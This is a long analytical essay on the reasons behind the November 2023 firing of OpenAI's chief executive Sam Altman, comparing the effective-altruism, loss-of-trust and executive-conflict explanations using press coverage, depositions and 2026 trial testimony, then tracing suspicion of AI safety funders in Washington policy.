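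As the story spread, writers linked more of the board to effective altruism. A week after the crisis ended, the student newspaper article *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (The Gazelle, 2023) still described "many members" of the board as effective altruists.

| Source | Date in November 2023 | Directors linked to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* | First reactions to the firing | Two of the remaining four |
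| Roberts | 20 | At least two, with Sutskever uncertain |
| The Daily Beast | About 20 or 21 | All four, through "tacit and explicit links" |
| Semafor | 21 | Three, with Sutskever as a sympathiser |
| Obsolete | 22 | Two |
| The Gazelle | 29 | "Many members" |

The firing took four votes, so a writer who linked only two directors to the movement still had to explain the other two.

Other publications treated the crisis as part of a wider conflict. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called it the most dramatic sign yet of a divide in Silicon Valley, with "doomers" on one side. The Wall Street Journal ran an article on a "fervent belief" that had split the Valley. The religious theme also appears in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, an essay that Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The essay drew on more than the directors' CVs, citing the Financial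 Times as having confirmed that the fight was over how quickly to commercialise AI. The EA reading therefore had some support in that week's reporting, mostly from unnamed people, as well as from investors with a grievance.

This coverage also introduced the two movements to people who had never heard of them. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observed that many outsiders first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried, and that effective accelerationism began to enter the mainstream with the OpenAI crisis. Its writer disliked both movements and thought they put a philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses.

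### What people in Washington said

The Daily Beast extended the argument from OpenAI's boardroom to public policy. The writer concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked the company, then turned to Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, its funding from Open Philanthropy, and Georgetown University's ties with China. In June 2023, Toner had argued in Foreign Affairs that regulating AI would not undermine American competitiveness with China, whose AI capabilities she thought people overstated. The writer replied that persecuted Uyghurs might disagree, and that effective altruists kept quiet about them because they needed China for a global regulator, but did not dispute her assessment of Chinese AI.

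This is an early case of a motive-based objection, which rests on who backs or funds a proposal rather than on what the proposal would do. The truth of Toner's claim about Chinese AI did not depend on who paid her salary.

Policy people were much less certain how the affair would affect concern about AI safety. On 21 November, Politico's *Altman's OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking* suggested that a coup "reportedly undertaken in the name of AI safety" could either increase Washington's interest in existential risk or discredit both that concern and effective altruism. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it would depend on why the board had acted. Policymakers might listen more closely to people warning about AI if evidence of a real danger emerged, but not if the directors had simply miscalculated. Either way, he expected more scrutiny of effective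 altruism, probably from both parties.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, another policy group, thought Shear's appointment might strengthen calls for regulation. He also cited a June 2023 post in which Shear said he would rather the Nazis took over the world forever than risk the end of all value on a coin flip. Kaushik did not see how that would help OpenAI's relationships in Washington. But much of his concern was that Microsoft might acquire most of OpenAI's staff and technology without antitrust review.

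Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023) predicted that turmoil at the top of leading AI companies would help persuade lawmakers of the need for rules, a prediction that is hard to reconcile with a backlash against safety.

Lawmakers said very little. According to Politico, spokespeople for Senators Schumer, Heinrich and Blumenthal did not respond, and those for Young and Josh Hawley declined to comment. Mike Rounds praised Altman's help on Capitol Hill but did not mention the directors' beliefs. By the following day, the trade press was explaining the dispute to policy readers. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023), a report on an expert panel, said the ousted directors had reportedly favoured slower and safer development.

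The Daily Wire's *Silicon Valley Rep Calls For OpenAI Transparency* (2023) reports that Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, said in a television interview on 27 November that the board should tell the public "what the safety concerns were". He mentioned speculation about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI system that could solve mathematical problems. Khanna assumed, as many people did, that safety had played a part in the crisis, but he did not treat the directors' worries as discreditable. ABC17 News' *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives* reported that other members of the House urged OpenAI to diversify its board, which now consisted of three white men.

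None of the legislators in this coverage blamed effective altruism for the firing. The closest remark from a lobbyist appears in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government and regulatory affairs, told reporters in November that supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, were furious and believed in "a cabal to kill open-source AI". Padilla was describing other people's suspicion and did not connect it with OpenAI's board. IBM also had a commercial interest, since it launched a consortium with Meta the following month to promote open-source AI.

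The same article, from around the end of December 2023, reports charges that effective altruists in Washington were a "cult" and had carried out an "infiltration". One critic brings up Bankman-Fried. Nobody in it mentions the firing of Sam Altman, though it had happened only six weeks earlier and would have helped the critics' case. They objected to Open Philanthropy's money and to the attention given to extinction at the expense of present harms. Politico had been reporting both objections before the crisis.

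### Replies from effective altruists

Effective altruists disagreed about what had happened and whether it had happened to them as a group. In *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, another EA Forum thread, one participant wrote that the crisis had divided the AI safety community from OpenAI's staff and, to some extent, from Silicon Valley as a whole, but that "we at least were the good guys". A second objected to such tribal language, saying that nobody on the forum knew the facts. A third replied that the description was literally accurate because the two effective altruists on the board were gone.

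A harsher commenter in *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* accused the movement of trying to "play politics" with Altman. The commenter said effective altruists had lent him money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, then avoided criticising him, and finally attacked him by surprise. The criticism is thoughtful, but it treats the vote as something the movement did. An outsider could reasonably take it as effective altruists confirming the EA reading, though the commenter knew no more about the directors' reasons than anybody else.

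The most direct rebuttal came from Obsolete, which argued that outsiders had misjudged the board's membership and had the comparison with FTX backwards. It also noted that Altman had lost his earlier job as head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator over concerns that he was putting his own interests first. But its writer also thought effective altruists relied too much on heroic individuals and too little on robust institutions, and OpenAI's structure had not withstood a charismatic founder backed by Microsoft.

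DailyAI quoted Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, making a similar point. He said that the board held power "on paper", as Altman himself had presented the arrangement, but that much of it really lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft.

By 29 November the blogger Scott Alexander was defending effective altruism's whole record, not only its part in the crisis, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Alexander, 2023). A sympathetic reader replied, accepting that the movement had done some very good things but doubting that Alexander had shown it to be good on balance. The reader worried that many leading effective altruists considered catastrophic risks the most important cause, so the good done by malaria nets could not settle whether the movement was good overall.

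In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander later listed the lessons people had drawn from the OpenAI affair. One was that anybody at the centre of a big story must tell their side immediately, or everyone will turn against them. Others were that boards should avoid causing disruption and that nobody should accuse a famous chief executive of deception without conclusive evidence. He observed that these were the opposite of the lessons of FTX, after which effective altruists had been blamed for trusting a founder too much. But Platformer thought the directors could not have won against someone as popular as Altman, no matter how well they explained themselves.

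### Rival explanations from the same weeks

Many observers thought money was the important part of the story. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, described a nonprofit "defanged" by extremely rich people who disliked its personnel decisions. It cited the new board of business figures and Microsoft's observer seat, and called the outcome a victory for effective accelerationists. Accelerationists, of whom the writer was a fierce critic, also saw it as a victory and were celebrating.

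This account convincingly explains how Altman got his job back, given Microsoft's job offers and the planned share sale. It explains much less about why he lost the job, and the writer admitted this, saying only that the for-profit and nonprofit sides had been in conflict. The journalist Kara Swisher had described a similar conflict, between Altman's faster, more commercial approach and the nonprofit's caution, in a thread that The Daily Beast quoted. Her version overlaps a good deal with the EA reading, but the caution in it comes from OpenAI's founding purpose, so a director could have shared it without any connection to effective altruism.

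Others blamed bad governance. Skeet (2023), a specialist in leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional*, written for Fortune, that the directors had made the right choice. In her view, a nonprofit board has cause to act if it believes its chief executive is not fulfilling the mission, even if caution is hard to sell to investors. But she thought Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI, because a director owes the organisation loyalty, and she pointed out that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without staff or funding. Platformer judged the board's performance more harshly but considered its worries legitimate. One result, it wrote, was that "AI safety folks have been made to look like laughingstocks".

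### What Altman's allies said in private

Altman's supporters had an interest in the EA reading, since it shifted attention from the accusation against him to his accusers' motives. It is not established whether they encouraged journalists to adopt it. Khosla made the argument under his own name, but Brockman, Altman's closest colleague, did not. His public statement, which O'Brien reported, said that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" by what the board had done, and did not attribute a motive to the directors. More than a year later, Altman thanked Brian Chesky of Airbnb and the investor Ron Conway for working around the clock to save the company. Fortune (2025) quoted him praising their calm, advice and contacts, but those remarks do not show what the two men told people about the board.

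Better evidence of private opinion emerged in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission went to trial. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the beginning of an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to colleagues early on Sunday 19 November 2023. He offered Microsoft's "best understanding" of the firing, beginning with the claim that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with his boss over a variety of issues. Scott was not on OpenAI's board, so the email is much better evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed that weekend than of what the directors were thinking.

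GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes another exhibit, a text conversation on 21 November in which Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed who should join a new board. Nadella objected to two candidates over their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Brad Smith thought Larry Summers was too "mercurial" to risk. Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo. On the same day, Semafor published an article naming D'Angelo as one of three directors with deep ties to effective altruism. Altman may have accepted D'Angelo only because he needed a deal, but he is very unlikely to have seen him as an ideologue who had to go.

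At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that he had wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". He called the old board's handling of Altman's firing "amateur city", and said nobody had given him a specific explanation for the firing beyond the public statement about Altman's candour.

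## What do later testimony and documents say about why Altman was fired?

The public eventually heard several specific reasons for the firing, though Nadella may never have heard one. The former directors say they fired Altman because they could not trust what he told them (the candour account). In November 2023 they supported this with one vague sentence. By May 2026 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati had all questioned Altman's honesty under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Evidence from the lawsuit also showed that the board talked to Anthropic about a merger over the weekend after the firing, which is the strongest support for the EA reading.

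### Interviews and an outside review

Toner gave the first fuller account in her December 2023 interview, saying the issue was trust, not AI safety. She offered little detail and was not under oath. She had also just lost her board seat after a week in which prominent investors called her a fanatic, so she had good reason to deny a safety motive whether or not she had one.

WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers had chosen, finished its review in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary and kept the full report private. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the directors were entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require them to.

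Outsiders cannot check these findings against the underlying evidence. Altman had helped negotiate the membership of the board on which Taylor and Summers sat, and a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to deny that its directors ever worried about the safety of its products. But a finding that Altman had done nothing wrong and was removed by ideologues would have suited him better.

Toner was much more specific in a podcast interview in May 2024, again not under oath. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found that the firing was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley had just argued in The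 Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims in the same publication.

Although this exchange was hostile, the old and new boards agreed that Altman was fired because the directors had stopped trusting him. They disagreed about whether that distrust was justified. In defending OpenAI's safety record, Taylor denied the motive that many of Altman's supporters had attributed to Toner. That denial suited both sides, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. OpenAI wanted customers to think its products were safe, and Toner wanted people to know that she had not acted from ideology.

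A report from that September points more towards safety as a motive. When Murati resigned from OpenAI, Fortune (2024) relayed the New York Times's reporting that the board had relied partly on her criticism of Altman to force him out. It also reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman was not paying attention to the risks of AI. These accounts were second-hand, but Sutskever soon answered questions himself.

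### Sutskever's 52-page memo

On 1 October 2025 Sutskever gave a videotaped deposition in San Francisco. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked most of the questions about the memo, and Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then tried to show how little anyone had checked it.

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had little to gain from calling Altman a liar, although he might also have wanted to justify his vote.

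Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Asked what he had wanted the board to do, he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

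Sutskever's account of how the memo came about does not fit the EA explanation well. He had been talking to the independent directors about Altman, and one of them asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever thought this was most likely D'Angelo, the independent director with the weakest connection to effective altruism. By November 2023, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If his memory is right, he had begun considering it by about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most of the product launches that observers later cited as the board's grievance.

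The complaints he discussed in the deposition were mainly about how Altman ran the company:

- **Jakub Pachocki:** Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever considered this lying.
- **Dario Amodei:** while Amodei still worked at OpenAI, he had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.
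- **GPT-4 Turbo:** Altman had allegedly misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about putting the model through the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed models before release.
- **Y Combinator:** the start-up incubator had supposedly pushed Altman out for similar behaviour.

Sutskever felt overall that Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. So one of his charges to the board was that Altman had been too soft on the man who went on to found Anthropic. This makes it unlikely that Sutskever was trying to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, its more cautious rival.

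### How well the memo stands up

The memo's main weakness is that so much of it came from one person. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. The Y Combinator story passed from Brad Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. When Eddy asked whether the model had gone through the safety board, Sutskever did not know.

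He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to other senior staff, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he never discussed with them whether anyone had. By 2025 he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand information could be useful as a reason to investigate further. He also said that the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced in board matters.

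These admissions weaken the memo as evidence of what Altman did, but they weaken it much less as evidence of the directors' motives. Directors can fire someone over a false story if they believe it. Sutskever made this case to the others in private and hoped nobody else would read it, so he wasn't trying to persuade the public. If he and the independent directors had mainly wanted to slow OpenAI down, 52 pages on Altman's treatment of his executives would have been an odd way to do it. A cynic could answer that Sutskever chose the charges most likely to win over D'Angelo, but even then D'Angelo would have based his vote on Altman's candour.

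Eddy also asked Sutskever to confirm that Toner was associated with Open Philanthropy, that the grant-maker was associated with Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Almost two years after the firing, OpenAI's lawyer was asking about the same connections that commentators had described in November 2023. These connections were clearly useful to her because Musk's side was presenting the old board as honest guardians of the charity.

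Sutskever testified that he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and had not interacted with either Toner or McCauley very often in 2023. He thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported it. Weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. This suggests that Sutskever and Toner had both come to distrust Altman but were not close allies in a common movement.

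Sutskever was less helpful to Toner on her remark that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Toner has said that she was answering a lawyer's threat. Sutskever remembered a meeting at which the executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied with something like "it would be consistent", and he thought she had put it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but said that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No'". Both accounts place the remark after the vote to fire Altman.

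### The merger talks with Anthropic

During the crisis, the press reported that Dario Amodei had refused to discuss a deal that might have merged Anthropic with OpenAI. But Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said the directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. They were excited about the idea, he said, but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the discussions ended very quickly.

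He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal because he did not want the companies to merge. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", or at least that none opposed it. He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but could not say definitely that anyone had argued for the merger.

Toner disputed this after the transcript was released. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger. The article says Sutskever named Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he did not. Sutskever was under oath, unlike Toner, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend from almost two years earlier, and she had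 been on the same calls. They agree that a call with Anthropic took place.

If Sutskever remembers correctly, the talk of merging with Anthropic is the best evidence for the EA reading. Anthropic was the rival with the reputation for caution, and directors who only wanted an honest chief executive did not need to give the company to a competitor. A merger would also have ended the race between two of the leading AI companies, which someone worried about catastrophe might want very much.

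The timing counts against the theory that Toner and McCauley fired Altman in order to merge with Anthropic. The directors had already removed Altman and put Murati in charge, and they considered Anthropic only after senior people had begun to quit and investors were pressing for Altman's return. By then they needed somebody to run the company. Sutskever had discussed Altman with the other directors for weeks or months, but he said that he learned of the merger proposal only after the vote, and that he hated it. If Toner and McCauley had planned the merger before the firing, they must have hidden it from Sutskever, whose vote they needed. When Eddy asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic during November 2023, Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definite.

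So the merger talks are fairly good evidence of whom some of the directors would have trusted with OpenAI, but weaker evidence of why the directors stopped trusting Altman. Proof that someone had discussed a merger before 17 November would make them much stronger evidence of the directors' motives, but Sutskever's testimony contains no such proof.

### The trial in May 2026

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and he wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. His lawyers therefore had a strong reason to call witnesses who thought Altman was dishonest. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk also presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Testimony that the board had fired Altman for neglecting safety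 would have helped Musk at least as much as testimony about lying, but the witnesses said much more about lying.

**Murati** testified first, in a recording that the jury saw on 6 May. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said that he had at times deceived her. Murati has since founded her own AI company, which makes her a competitor. But in November 2023 she worked to bring Altman back and signed the staff letter, so she is hard to dismiss as an enemy who wanted him gone. Her testimony also partly addresses the memo's weakness, because the jury heard some of the memo's substance from the person who had supplied it.

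**Toner** testified by video the same week. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a longer version, which also includes his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints to the board from two members of his management team. Toner said that the decision started with Sutskever, who had come to her with his concerns. His own account agrees, so the effort to remove Altman did not begin with either of the directors from the effective altruism movement.

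Her deposition differs slightly from the podcast on how she learned of ChatGPT's release. In the deposition, she said she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. On the podcast, in 2024, she had said that the directors found out on Twitter. Both accounts may be true of different people, and in both, Altman did not tell her.

On 7 May the jury watched parts of **McCauley**'s deposition. She described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and worries that senior staff had raised, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also thought that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty, and she called the result a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026). Like Toner, McCauley lost her seat over the firing and has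 an interest in showing that it was justified.

McCauley added that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees after the firing to say there had been "an evil coup". This is hearsay, and the phrase does not mention effective altruism. If the reports were accurate, though, Altman and his closest colleague were attributing sinister motives to the board at a time when it was telling staff almost nothing.

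**Shivon Zilis**, who had left the board in March 2023, also described doubts about Altman's candour. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she was troubled by, among other incidents, a proposal for OpenAI to sign a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had a significant stake. He and Brockman had disclosed their investments to the board, but the deal surprised Zilis, and she could not see why OpenAI should bet so much on an unproven technology. She has four children with Musk, so a jury could reasonably discount what she said in his favour. But her complaint was not about slowing AI, and nobody had counted her among the board's effective altruists.

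**Sutskever** testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed the memo and said that Altman's behaviour had reduced trust and productivity at the company. He said he had changed sides in November 2023 and signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. His testimony suggests that he regretted the consequences of the firing but still believed the charges, although many people had taken his public regret as an admission that the charges were wrong.

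Nadella did not think safety was the problem. His opinion is weak evidence of the directors' motives, because he took no part in the board's discussions and his company, Microsoft, was a defendant with a huge investment to protect.

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He attributed the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

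In the answers that reporters quoted, Altman did not tell the jury that a faction had removed him to stop AI development. He described a misunderstanding over what he had told people, which is also the subject of the candour account. His defence is possible. A chief executive who tells each person what that person wants to hear may not think of it as lying, though the people who later compare notes may see it only that way.

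Molo's list of four witnesses is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The four do agree, but their beliefs are only partly independent, because Sutskever got much of his material from Murati and the independent directors got much of theirs from Sutskever. Toner and McCauley did have direct experience of what Altman told the board or left out, and Sutskever had direct experience of what Altman told him and Pachocki.

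### What the verdict decided

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and he did not file until 2024. Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" that Musk had sued too late.

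The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. They also did not need to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Law360 reported that the jury never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, but SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that the jury had rejected that claim as too late as well. An antitrust part of the case remained open, and Musk said he would appeal.

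The jury was not asked why the board had fired Altman, so OpenAI's victory over Musk does not establish whether the former directors' accusations against Altman are true.

### Three explanations compared

The accounts now available support three main explanations for the firing, and one would expect the directors' private dealings to look different under each.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
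|---|---|---|---|
| A wish to slow AI | Private complaints about speed and product launches; a cautious successor; the directors closest to effective altruism taking the lead | Sutskever's reported alarm about Altman's attention to risk; Shear's appointment; the merger talks with Anthropic | Sutskever started the effort; the board first chose Murati; the memo's summary charge is lying; Toner and OpenAI's review both denied it |
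| Loss of trust | Complaints about particular falsehoods; directors keeping their plans from Altman; similar doubts among people outside effective altruism | The memo and its secrecy; sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati; Zilis's doubts | The directors gave no example in November 2023 and apparently checked few of the memo's claims; Altman denies deceiving them |
| Conflict among executives | Senior staff bringing their grievances to the board; a long-standing wish to replace Altman | Sutskever's reliance on Murati; the dispute involving Pachocki; the second memo about Brockman; Sutskever's year of waiting | The independent directors were not part of these rivalries and had complaints of their own, such as ChatGPT's release |

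Loss of trust explains the most evidence and conflicts with the fewest facts. It also explains why the directors gave Altman no warning, which puzzled people in 2023. If they had merely disagreed with him about strategy, they could have argued it out at a board meeting. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman would talk his way out of anything, and directors who believed that had a reason to act before Altman found out.

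Conflict among executives explains how the complaints reached the board. Kevin Scott of Microsoft suspected this at the time and told colleagues that Sutskever was increasingly at odds with Altman. But the conflict is hard to separate from the loss of trust, because most of the lies Sutskever alleged were things Altman had told executives about their colleagues or their jobs. The three independent directors, who had no jobs at OpenAI to win or lose, still had to decide that the memo was serious enough to justify firing Altman, even if an unfriendly reader could call it office politics.

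The four directors may also have voted to fire Altman for different reasons. Sutskever may have cared most about how Altman treated the research staff, and Toner and McCauley about their inability to oversee the company. Any of them may also have wanted slower development, but the testimony is strong evidence against that being the reason all four shared.

### Safety and candour together

Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI. He was complaining about honesty, and he gave safety as a reason why honesty mattered. People who argued about the firing often asked whether it was about safety or honesty, but a director could care about both.

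GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest example. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. If so, the directors had both a safety problem and a candour problem. Sutskever did not know whether the model went through the review, so the facts remain in doubt. But believing that Altman had misled people about the review would have been enough reason for the directors to object, even if they did not think the model was dangerous.

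David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this argument for Musk at the trial. Asked to assume that the allegation was true, he said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was core to OpenAI's mission and the board needed complete and reliable information from the chief executive. Musk's side had paid Schizer between $300,000 and $375,000 by his own estimate, at $1,500 an hour, and he was reasoning from facts that Musk's lawyers supplied. But his general point is hard to dispute, because the directors who did not work at OpenAI could not inspect its models themselves.

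McCauley made a similar connection, saying that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Wanting to hear the truth is different from wanting slower development, so none of this makes the EA reading true, even indirectly. If the directors mainly wanted the truth, they would have accepted a chief executive who released products as quickly as Altman but kept the board fully informed. This can't be tested, but Toner's evidence about ChatGPT gives some indication. Her paper on costly signals shows that she had doubts about the effects of the release, but her complaint under oath was that she had to find out about it from someone other than Altman.

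## Did suspicion of motives change how Washington treated safety proposals?

From December 2023 onwards, critics in Washington often objected to AI safety measures because of who funded or supported them, though hardly anyone mentioned the firing of Sam Altman. While Joe Biden was president, these objections brought the supporters a good deal of scrutiny but rarely stopped the measures. Under Donald Trump, some of the critics held power, and the suspicion did more damage.

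Most of the early disputes concerned Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023, less than three weeks before the firing. It required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government records of their training and the results of safety tests. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to develop AI safety standards. In November the government set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to help carry this out. The order was a moderate safety proposal, since it asked for reports and tests and did not halt anyone's work.

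### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, had helped the White House write the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the effective altruists. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a newsletter about the investigation, placed RAND in a growing "influence network" backed by technology money.

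RAND did not deny that it had helped with Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said it did research on important topics and then shared it. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contained the reporting requirements.

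On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior researcher at RAND, gave a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations in public testimony. Senator Ted Cruz later found all six in the order and cited them as evidence of RAND's influence, in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. They do suggest that RAND had a lot of influence, but they had been public for almost six weeks when Biden signed the order.

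Matheny's other positions raised concern about a possible conflict of interest, which did not depend on suspicion of effective altruism. He was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic and which the company announced in September 2023. A month later, the president issued requirements for AI companies, which Matheny's organisation had helped to write.

Federal agencies continued to carry out the order despite the reporting. In April 2024 the White House announced that they had completed every action due within the order's first 180 days.

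### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning in connection with the new institute. They included the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

The lawmakers were unhappy with how NIST was choosing the recipients. According to the Politico article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition. It did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a staff briefing in December. The lawmakers also doubted the quality of much AI safety research, complaining that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited as an example a RAND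 report on AI and biological risks that had not gone through academic peer review.

These objections concern content and procedure, and they would apply whoever was paying RAND. The lawmakers did not name RAND as a likely recipient, but an AI researcher and a policy professional at a technology company did, anonymously. Both told Politico that committee members and staff were worried about RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and growing interest in existential risk. If they were right, the committee also had an objection based on motives that it preferred not to put in writing. The policy professional also had a substantive complaint, that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks, while NIST's whole purpose is careful measurement.

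The dispute began before the OpenAI crisis. Committee staff heard about the grants fifteen days before the board fired Altman, and the letter came three weeks after the crisis ended.

NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. Despite their complaints, the lawmakers did not turn against the institute itself. In February 2024, Lofgren and five other members asked for an additional $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). About two weeks later, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute.

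### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign because the Commerce Department was about to give Paul Christiano a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. Christiano is a computer scientist who used to run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend. The staff supposedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a related view that gives priority to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

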